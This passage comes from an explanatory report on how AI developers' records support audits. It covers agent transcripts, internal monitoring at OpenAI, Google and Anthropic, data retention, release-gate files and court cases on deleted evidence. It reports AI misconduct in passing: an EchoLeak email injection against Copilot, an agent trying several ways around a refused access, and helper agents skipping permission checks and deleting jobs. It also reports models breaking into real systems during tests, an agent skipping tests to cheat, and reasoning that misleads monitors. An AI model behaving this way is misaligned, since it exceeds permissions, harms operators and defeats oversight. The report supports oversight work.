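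Ezell and colleagues also tried to analyse EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These two faults would need different fixes. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the chain of thought and the outputs to tell them apart.

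Even a complete transcript covers only what passed through the agent. For example, if an agent uses a browser, the saved screenshots may not show whether the user had accepted a website's data-collection terms in an earlier session. The developer can record such details if the agent runs in the developer's own browser, but if it runs in the customer's browser, the customer may have the only record of them.

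### Who approved the action, and who can undo it

Transcripts are usually better at showing what an agent did than whether it was allowed to. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent sending a message but may not show which request authorised that recipient, which company policy permitted the message, or who can retract it. Similarly, a code history can preserve every edit without showing why the agent was allowed to change another team's file.

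Like engineers' experiment trackers, agents' logs contain what people need for the job at hand, which Shi and DiFranzo observe is mostly debugging. But a colleague whose work an agent overwrote needs to know who gave the agent permission and how to recover the work.

They looked for this gap in 63 public documents about agents: 46 research papers and 17 other items, mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. A coder noted whether each document clearly described certain functions.

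| Function | Documents that clearly describe it (of 63) |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Monitoring or transcripts | 37 |
| The limits of the agent's authority | 17 |
| Handing a problem to someone else | 7 |
| A pause for review before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for affected people to challenge the action | 1 |

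A document that mentioned human review without saying when it took place counted only as a partial description. For pauses before consequential actions, 40 of the 63 were partial. Repeating a failed task did not count as repairing its effects, since sending a second email, for example, doesn't recall the first.

These counts don't show how many companies lack such controls. Shi and DiFranzo studied published documents rather than transcripts, and a paper on how well an agent books flights wouldn't usually need to describe the refund procedure. Only one person did the main coding, and nobody measured whether a second coder would have agreed. The same imbalance appeared in the 17 documents that weren't academic papers. Nine of them clearly described monitoring or transcripts, one described a pause for review, and none described a way to undo the effects.

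An auditor who receives transcripts should therefore also ask for the approvals and the permission policy in force at the time. These are easier to match to the transcript if each action has the same identifier in every record. Shi and DiFranzo propose using such identifiers to make different versions of the record for different readers. An engineer could see the full transcript, an auditor the permissions and policy version, and an affected customer a short notice of what happened and whom to contact. Fewer people would then read the private material in the full transcript.

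The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates traceable identity from auditability in its principles for managing agents. A log can be easy to audit and still leave an investigator unsure whose agent took an action, particularly when one agent starts others.

### How developers monitor their own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, tool calls and their results, and looks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules. It then assigns a category and a severity level and alerts staff to suspicious cases. People see only the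 sessions the monitor flags, which OpenAI says limits intrusion on employees' privacy.

Over five months the system covered tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. The safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed these alerts. In one case, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways around the restriction before it complied. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less common but did not stop.

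The monitor also caught everything that employees had reported independently, as well as cases they had not reported. This is encouraging, but the test is easy because employees can report only what they notice. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misconduct in real use. Without that figure, zero alerts at the highest level are hard to interpret. If the monitor catches 90% of such sessions, it has a 1% chance of missing two out of two, but if it catches only 5%, it has a 36% chance of missing 20 out of 20.

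Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups. That could be up to 20,000 unmonitored sessions in every 20 million. These sessions are not a random sample, since an unusual setup may also lack other standard controls.

Google's disclosure is less detailed. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, describe an internal prototype that reviews coding agents' transcripts after the fact and escalates findings to people. By June 2026 it had analysed a million tasks. Most of the flagged events came from agents that had misunderstood their task or been too eager to complete it, rather than from hostile intent. Shah and Flynn don't give the number of flagged events, but they name three measures for comparing such systems: the share of traffic monitored, the share of misconduct caught, and the time taken to respond. OpenAI has published figures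 for the first and third, but not for the share of misconduct caught in real use.

Anthropic has disclosed more about the gaps in its monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's 186-page report, lists how much of each kind of internal traffic Anthropic's automated monitors read. The company's report covers events up to mid-July.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share monitored |
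|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Response only | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding-agent software | Request and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Request and response | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Request and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

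A further automated stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for researchers to read. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

The Risk Report describes an incident that Anthropic could not fully explain because it had no transcript. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but it cannot confirm this. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had listed informal monitoring by staff during ordinary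 work as one of its safeguards, alongside automated monitoring and reviews of code changes. Informal monitoring did reveal this problem, but only after the deletion, when staff noticed that the jobs were gone.

Sometimes a company has the transcripts but nobody has read them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the models might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, and they discovered a fourth incident, from January. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, asks whether the company would notice serious misconduct, given that it found the first three incidents only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

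Anthropic was able to search again because it had kept the files. Its September assessment of the four incidents describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This search provides much better evidence than the first, although it depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by Claude. Bengio and colleagues warn that when developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight.

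### Why most alerts can be false

Monitors have to search for rare events among a very large number of ordinary ones. Suppose a hypothetical company's agents run 10 million sessions, 100 of which involve serious misconduct. Its monitor detects 90% of those 100 and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest.

- True alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90.
- False alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.001 = about 10,000.
- Share of alerts that are true: 90 ÷ 10,090 = about 0.9%.

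A reviewer would have to open about 112 alerts to find one bad session. Anthropic's researchers receive 50 transcripts a week, and at that rate reviewing all the alerts would take nearly four years. For half the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000.

The company could set the monitor to flag fewer sessions, but it would then miss more bad ones. It could also add a second monitor to check the alerts. If that monitor passed on 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would receive 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones. That is a manageable number, but nine more bad sessions would be missed. The calculation assumes that the second monitor does not repeat the first one's mistakes, which two copies of one model reading the same transcript might well do.

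Sampling is a cheaper way to reduce the work, but it is poorly suited to rare events. If the company monitored a random 0.2% of sessions, it would have an 82% chance of missing all 100 bad ones. That chance could be even higher if the bad sessions all came from one employee's unusual setup that the monitoring did not cover.

OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts are far fewer than this example would suggest, at no more than about one per 20,000 sessions across at least 20 million sessions. People can realistically review that many, but a low alert rate could come from either a very accurate monitor or one that misses a great deal.

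Researchers can estimate how much a monitor misses by running it on cases that people have already identified. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did this with a monitor that looks for models cheating during tests. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that they had found by hand. They still describe the resulting counts as lower bounds. The method is reliable only to the extent that the known examples resemble the misconduct that nobody has found.

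Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A log of alerts is therefore incomplete unless it records who closed each alert and why.

### The chain of thought as evidence

Monitors rely heavily on the chain of thought because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that cheated in an evaluation by skipping tests of its code and described this strategy in its chain of thought. But the chain of thought is text the model generates, like its answers, rather than a record of the computation that led to the action. It can leave out a consideration that affected the model's choice, or give a reason that did not affect it.

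In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It based this on what the models had repeatedly written. In September, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their own statements.

Anthropic's researchers reran the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual tool results from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system. Anthropic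 concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing its task, and found that such reasoning can mislead a monitor.

An investigator can use the chain of thought as a lead and check it against the tool calls and their results. Experiments like Anthropic's are a stronger test, but they require the same model version and the complete inputs, which is another reason to keep the less readable parts of a transcript.

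Training can also make the written reasoning less reliable. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Developers therefore try not to reward or penalise the chain of thought, but they don't always succeed. In spring 2026 Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused some training runs to do so. In April it froze changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. OpenAI reported similar accidents with some of its models, though not GPT-5.5. It saw no clear decline in how useful the reasoning was for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An auditor therefore needs the model's training records to judge how far to trust its chain of thought.

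Models might also write down less of their reasoning in future. For *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report from May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the literature. They considered five sources of information about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, the activity inside it, the design of its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

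This is a forecast based largely on expert judgement. If it is right, a developer's records could become less informative after it switches to a newer model, even if it keeps every transcript and doesn't change its logging.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report such changes, design systems that remain open to oversight, and invest in fallback methods. Shah and Flynn expect that Google will have to analyse agents' behaviour, and perhaps the models' inner workings, once reading the chain of thought is no longer enough. Tool calls and their results would remain in the logs, but they are less helpful for telling a mistake from a deliberate act.

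### What companies keep about customers

Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the company does not store their data unless the law requires it. If an incident happens on such an account, the developer may have nothing to give an investigator. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict eligibility rules for these agreements, which could at least exclude some customers likely to misuse the models.

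By August 2026 Anthropic planned to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero retention. According to rud.is, the company wants to detect hacking campaigns and attempts to develop biological weapons, where each request may look harmless and the pattern appears only across many of them. It also wants to detect people who steal a customer's account and use it to attack that customer. Anthropic had seen such attacks and caught several only by comparing requests over time. Security teams commonly make the same argument for keeping other kinds of logs. Some heavily regulated customers may leave over the change, according to rud.is.

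Keeping logs for 30 days allows enough time to detect many campaigns but little time for an investigation. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident. If those transcripts had been customer logs under a 30-day rule, they would have been deleted months before the discovery.

Raw transcripts can also make up for a failure in the monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a fault that disabled the filters for eleven months, until April 2026, in chats with contractors who were giving feedback on Anthropic's models. According to rud.is, the same setting also disabled the logging of anything the filters would have flagged, so the alert log was empty. Anthropic could still check for misuse because it had kept the transcripts, and it later ran a newer classifier over them. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts,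 not counting deliberate tests, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

### Studying use without reading individual chats

Researchers can often study how people use AI without seeing individual conversations. In a pilot called Anthropic Insights, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for researchers at Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 coding sessions for METR. It sorted the material into clusters, and its staff reviewed every cluster before sharing the results. Anthropic also studied its coding tool through a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people.

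Such studies can show what people commonly use a model for and how this changes when the company releases a new one. They are much less useful for investigating misconduct. At the rate in the illustrative example, a sample of 250,000 sessions would contain two or three bad ones, too few to form a sizable cluster. The Insights pilot also excluded business accounts and customers who use the models through the API, so it could not show what their agents were doing. Because the company runs the analysis and reviews the output, outside researchers must trust it to share unflattering results.

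Misuse reports provide the detail that aggregate studies remove. In a threat intelligence report from September 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes people who used its models for attacks between December 2025 and August 2026. It gives each group a code name and tries to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of its work. The cases are useful to security teams elsewhere, but they include only misuse that the company detected and decided to publish, so researchers cannot use them to work out how common misuse is.

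### The ChatGPT preservation order

A court can stop a company from deleting its customers' chats. In 2025 OpenAI was defending copyright claims by *The New York Times* and other publishers and authors, who wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

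OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In June, it said publicly that the order affected most ChatGPT accounts and many API customers, but not its Enterprise and Edu products or customers with zero retention agreements. It objected that the demand conflicted with its privacy commitments to users, most of whom had nothing to do with the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order later that month.

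The general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the logs already saved remained available for the case. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected because it wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. Judge Stein rejected its objections in January 2026.

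The case was about copyright, but litigants can also ask a court for conversations that a company stored for safety, even if their claim has nothing to do with safety. Removing names and account numbers reduces the harm, but someone who has described an illness, an employer and a family dispute in one chat may still be recognisable. The plaintiffs' concern was also reasonable, because a company that deletes its logs on schedule may destroy the only evidence of what its product did.

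As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose that a company keep complete logs for a limited period and extend that period when an incident needs investigation. The company could also set a longer period from the start for agents that help with financial decisions, make purchases through a customer's account or view material about weapons. It would then delete most ordinary chats on schedule. But the company has to decide which sessions are risky before it knows which ones an investigator will need.

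## Test results, release decisions and internal messages

Transcripts and monitoring logs show how a model behaved, and a different set of records shows how people decided whether to release it. Most safety frameworks depend on the claim that the company followed its own rules for release. An auditor can check that claim by tracing a single release through the records, from the first test to the first user.

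### The records behind one release

Imagine a developer whose framework bars a model from release until staff have tested it for help with biological weapons and the head of safety has signed a risk assessment. The company releases a model on 16 March. If it followed its release gate, the file might look like this:

- **2–6 March:** raw test transcripts, with the checkpoint's identifier, the prompts, the tools available to the model and all its answers.
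- **9 March:** a results report, which turns the transcripts into scores.
- **11 March:** a risk assessment, which explains why those scores are acceptable given the planned safeguards.
- **12 March:** the approval, with a name, a time and a model version, and the minutes of the safety committee's discussion.
- **13 March:** a recorded exception. One test turns out to have crashed, and the head of safety allows the release if staff repeat it by 30 March.
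- **16 March:** an entry in the deployment log, which software writes when the model starts serving customers.

Any of these may be missing, late or at odds with another record.

| Record | If missing | If late | If it contradicts another record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts | Nobody can check the scores or how hard the testers tried | The reported scores came from other runs | The company tested a different model from the one it released |
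| Results report | The approver may have relied on a verbal summary | The approver decided before the scores were final | Someone made an error or picked the runs |
| Risk assessment | Nobody recorded why the scores were acceptable | Staff may have written reasons to fit a decision already made | It relies on a safeguard that the product lacked |
| Approval | Someone skipped the gate or approved orally | The company released first and approved afterwards | The signatory lacked authority or approved another version |
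| Minutes | The committee may not have discussed the release | The writer relied on memory, perhaps knowing how the release went | Members heard a different account of the results |
| Exceptions | There were none, or nobody wrote them down | Someone may have relabelled a breach as an exception | The exception had expired or covered another test |
| Deployment log | The release has no independent date | Some users may have had the model earlier | Customers got the model before the approval, or got another version |

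Most of these faults have innocent explanations. An approver may have read the scores on a dashboard days before anyone finished the report, and the dashboard's access log could confirm it. Interviews can partly make up for missing meeting minutes. But no later paperwork can correct the order in which the tests, approval and release took place.

The version number in test records also needs checking, because developers often keep training a model until shortly before release and the tests may cover an earlier checkpoint. Testing an earlier checkpoint can be reasonable, but then the risk assessment has to explain why the later training made little difference. Scher and Thiergart list making sure that testers evaluate the right model among the main difficulties of checking evaluations. They suggest establishing that the code and weights are the same in testing as in deployment.

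### How an auditor tests the file

A company can have complete records and still have controls that don't work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2017 data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax. Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them. Gomez and colleagues conclude that governance audits, which rely mainly on interviews and documents, are cheap and stay valid for longer than tests of a model, but that their findings need to be corroborated with evidence from the systems themselves.

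Auditors don't always get that corroboration. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions, according to Gomez and colleagues, and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. This approach protects secrets, but a wrong answer from the company would carry over into the review.

A stronger check is to re-run some of the company's own evaluations on the released model. The scores won't match exactly, because models generate answers with some randomness. Suppose the results report gives 30 solved tasks out of 100, and the framework requires extra safeguards at 35 or more. Two runs of the same test on the same model could easily differ by up to about 13 tasks. If the model solves 38 in the auditor's run, chance can explain the gap, but the auditor should repeat the test because 38 is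 above the threshold. If it solves 50, the gap is too large to attribute to chance and needs another explanation. The company may have tested an earlier checkpoint, or its testers may have given the model worse tools.

The auditor also needs a list of every run, including those that staff left out of the report. If a model solves 40 tasks on average and the company runs the test ten times, the lowest score will typically be about 32. A company that reported only that run could avoid the extra safeguards without making up any numbers. Honest teams also discard runs, usually because something crashed, so the auditor should check that someone recorded the reason before seeing the score.

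Drafts of the system card are also useful because they show how its wording changed before publication. A draft might say that testers "could not rule out" a dangerous ability, while the published card says they "found no evidence" of it. Both statements can be true of the same test, but they leave readers with different impressions. The auditor can trace the change to a new result, a correction or a comment from the communications team. Some deletions are legitimate, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous.

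To check timing, an auditor should prefer times that software recorded to dates that people typed into a document. To check approvals, the auditor should pick releases from the deployment log and look for the approval behind each one, because a sample drawn from the approvals will never include a release that nobody approved. If a company made 40 releases and significant changes in a year and skipped the gate for four, a random sample of 10 would miss all four 30% of the time, and a sample of 20 would miss them about 5% of the time.

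The auditor should also ask for a case in which the framework led the company to change a decision, for example by delaying a release, adding a filter or withholding a model from some customers. The records should show the original plan, the test result and the new plan, in that order. If there is no such case, the models may have been safe enough, or staff may fill in the forms after the decision is final.

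Gomez and colleagues put major model releases at roughly 110 days apart, while companies in most industries audit even high-risk areas about once a year, so three releases could pass between audits. For urgent cases, including a deployment without the required safety sign-off, Gomez and colleagues suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks, which provide more limited assurance but might finish before the next major release.

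### What minutes and messages add

The approval of 12 March shows that the head of safety signed, but not what they knew. Suppose an engineer wrote to a manager on 10 March that the tests had used outdated prompts and probably understated the model's abilities, and the manager replied that the launch date was fixed. The formal file would look the same, but the messages would show that an engineer had objected, that a manager knew of the problem and that the deadline played a part.

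Minutes are less revealing, and often record who attended and what was decided but little of the argument. An auditor can compare the minutes with the slides that members received, which show what management chose to tell them.

Messages can also mislead, because colleagues joke, exaggerate and continue conversations that began in person. The engineer's message might refer to a test that the team repeated the next day. An auditor who finds it should check the test logs for 10 and 11 March before drawing any conclusion.

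Often, though, no such message is available. The chat software may have deleted it, the conversation may have taken place on a private phone, a lawyer may have grounds to withhold it, or staff may have learned not to put such things in writing.

### Google's deleted chats

Google's recent competition cases show how automatic deletion can destroy evidence. By default, the company's internal chat software deleted many one-to-one messages after 24 hours. When lawsuits required Google to preserve evidence, it left employees to turn on chat history themselves for relevant conversations.

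Judge James Donato, who heard Epic Games's case over Google's app store, found in March 2023 that this was not enough. According to a press release that Publicnow (2024) distributed, he awarded lawyers' fees and told the jury it could consider the failure when deciding whether Google had acted anticompetitively. The jury found against Google that December.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in the US government's case about its search engine. He expressed surprise at how far the company went to avoid a paper trail and said sanctions over the chats might be warranted, but he declined to impose them. Judge Leonie Brinkema also ruled against Google on 17 April 2025, in a 115-page decision on its advertising business. IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025) reports that she found a "systemic disregard" of the rules on preserving evidence. Bloomberg Government's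 *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reports that she saw no need for sanctions because the government had won on the evidence that survived.

Three judges criticised the same practice, but the direct penalties were mild. Nobody can now establish what the deleted chats contained. Donato responded with an adverse inference, which allows a jury to assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep it. An auditor has no such power, but can decline to confirm that a company complied with its release gate if the relevant messages are gone. If messages had been deleted after 24 hours, the engineer's warning of 10 March would have disappeared before the approval on 12 March.

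The judges also objected to Google's use of legal privilege, which protects confidential communication between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* describes criticism of chief executive Sundar Pichai, who admitted marking emails as privileged just to indicate that they were confidential. An auditor can therefore learn little from a privilege label alone. The auditor can ask for a list of withheld documents with their dates, authors and general subjects, and question entries in which no lawyer gave advice.

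Legal privilege has a proper purpose here too, because staff should be able to ask a lawyer whether a release would break the law without creating evidence against the company. But when the lawyer's answer is part of the release decision, the auditor needs to know what it was.

### Bankers' private phones

US financial firms have to keep many of their business communications. For years their staff also used WhatsApp, text messages and other channels that the firms did not archive, which regulators call off-channel communication. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets, fined JPMorgan $75 million in December 2021 for related record-keeping and reporting violations, according to a later CFTC release. On 27 September 2022, the CFTC announced penalties of more than $710 million against 11 institutions (CFTC, 2022).

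By the time of a later case against a Canadian bank, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had fined 27 institutions a total of $1.237 billion, according to FX News Group's *CFTC imposes $30M fine on Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought similar cases, and in January 2025 it settled with 12 more firms for over $63 million. BCLP, a law firm, notes that one of them paid only $600,000 because it had reported itself. The SEC says it has brought 95 actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, in a statement republished by CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). Together the two regulators imposed about $3.5 billion.

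The method of detection is useful for auditors of AI companies. According to Global Relay's *CFTC fines two firms for firm-wide use of unapproved comms*, investigators examined a sample of employees' personal devices at two firms, and everyone in the sample had broken their firm's policy. The offenders included supervisors whose job was to prevent such violations. An auditor who read only the policy or the official archive would have found nothing wrong.

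In April 2026, the SEC's present leadership disowned this campaign, saying that the cases had identified no direct harm to investors and were a misallocation of resources. The criticism is partly fair, since many of the messages were probably about routine matters such as meeting times. But evidence of harm might have been in the messages that the firms failed to keep, which weakens the finding of no harm.

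Deletion can also be deliberate. In February 2021 the CFTC charged a trader with making false or misleading statements about deleting messages from a personal device after the regulator had asked for them to be preserved. AI developers fall under different retention laws, so the banks' experience is useful mainly as evidence of how people behave. Bank staff at all levels used the channels they preferred, despite a strict duty to keep records and the risk of large fines.

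### What *Musk v. OpenAI* revealed about safety reviews

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026 and, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, revealed Brockman's private journal, personal text messages and emails. ABC News reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks. But evidence about safety reviews was admitted because it might show whether OpenAI's leaders had kept to the mission.

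Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition about the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviews models before release. She said Altman had told her that, according to the legal department, a new model did not need to go through the board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No" (TechYes, 2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. His account did not match Altman's, and she made sure the model went through the board, according to AI Directory.

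Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made the stronger claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra, which covered the trial day by day, presents this as something Molo expected to prove. If Murati was describing the same model, her testimony supports the claim that Altman made a false statement but conflicts with the claim that there was no review. The safety board's file and the deployment log could show whether the review took place. The legal department's advice would help establish whether the statement was false, but OpenAI might have been able to withhold it as privileged.

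Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but wanted the company to set strong precedents for more powerful ones, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. An auditor who consulted only OpenAI's deployment log might have missed this release, because the first users were Microsoft's.

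Tasha McCauley, a member of the nonprofit board that fired Altman in November 2023, testified that the directors had little confidence in the information they received, which was their main way of overseeing the company. TechCrunch also reports that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. Board minutes could support that claim. If the launch doesn't appear in the minutes of any meeting before November 2022, the directors probably didn't hear about it at those meetings.

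Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours while Altman was trying to return as chief executive (The Verge Today, 2026). When he asked whether things were going in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). An investigator can use these precisely timed messages to reconstruct much of what the two believed that night. They are much weaker evidence of why the board had acted, or of whether its concerns about oversight were justified.

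Musk's side saw the evidence as a pattern of leaders avoiding control. His lawyers cited testimony from Murati, former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and former director Helen Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Their hired expert, former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, said a board could not accept a skipped safety review even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depended on Molo proving the facts.

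OpenAI argued that Musk wanted to undermine a competitor to his own company, xAI. It used some of the same witnesses for its own case. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that lawyers played recordings of McCauley and Murati to show that OpenAI's leaders had believed they needed massive outside investment. Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". Campbell accepted that building artificial general intelligence probably required a lot of money and gave her "speculative opinion" that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt suggested Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge.

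Lawyers on both sides had a chance to challenge the sworn testimony about how OpenAI handled safety reviews in 2023, but no court has ruled on whether it is true. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026). It also never reached the questions of whether Microsoft had aided a breach and whether Musk's own conduct should defeat his claim, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

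Anyone who uses this testimony should check the recordings or transcripts. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Murati said Altman was "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* has Musk as the person creating chaos.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Murati had heard that the legal department had cleared a model, so she checked with Kwon, who would know. An interviewer can check claims across a company in the same way, by putting one question to several people separately. It helps to ask about a specific event, such as the last time a test result delayed a release, because people can describe a policy they have never seen anyone follow.

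Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking a wide range of claims about AI development, and point to strong precedents. These methods are particularly useful for finding records that are missing from the archive. For example, a member of a private WhatsApp group can mention that it exists, which a search of company email would not reveal. A whistleblower can also tell an auditor which week's messages to request.

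The trial also shows the limits of this kind of evidence. People testified in 2026 about events of 2023 or earlier, and some had a large financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam acknowledged under cross-examination that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million. Schizer charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned at least $300,000.

Former employees may also stand to lose money by opposing a company. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, asked to file a brief in the case. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot if Musk won. That makes it harder to dismiss him as self-interested, but he could still be wrong about matters he did not witness. People who leave a company and then speak out are also not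 a representative sample of its staff.

Whistleblower programmes also need people to sort the reports. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals and paid about $60 million to 48 whistleblowers, according to its statement on CLS Blue Sky Blog. An AI company with a few thousand staff would generate far fewer reports, but someone must still distinguish those about a bypassed release gate from those about a quarrel with a manager, and some will involve both. Staff may also stay silent for fear of losing their jobs or equity, so a year without reports is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. Legal protection for whistleblowers can reduce that fear, but someone who reports on a meeting of four people is still easy to identify.

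### Candour and privacy

Many employees would reasonably object to an auditor reading their messages, because work chats mention illnesses, complaints about managers and requests for leave. Auditor access could also reduce safety. An engineer who suspects a test is flawed needs to be able to say so before there is proof. If outsiders could read the message a year later, the engineer might phone a colleague instead, and the company would lose the record and perhaps the warning.

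Requesting fewer messages would solve part of the problem. An auditor of the March release, for example, could request messages from the testing and release channels between 2 and 16 March, and only where the formal records conflict or leave a gap. Someone inside the company could remove personal material first, but the auditor would then need a way to check what that person had removed.

Who reads the records also matters. Gomez and colleagues describe an arrangement in which only the company's internal auditors, or only their chief, see the most sensitive material, and outside specialists work from validated answers. Staff might find this less intrusive, but the outsiders would depend on auditors who are employed by the company and may have helped design the release process. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before anyone audits controls they recently worked on.

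A company can also reduce the need to read messages by adding a field for objections to the approval form and requiring the approver to answer each one before signing. The engineer's concern about outdated prompts would then enter the formal file on 10 March. This only works if objecting is safe, which an auditor could check by looking at what happened to the people who used the field. If the field were empty on every form, the auditor would have a reason to start interviewing staff.

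## Measuring from company records how much AI research is automated

As AI takes over more of the coding, experiments and analysis at frontier developers, fewer people may know the work well enough to notice a flawed test and object to it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this change. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, and seven from records of the company's operations and organisation.

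### The oversight gap

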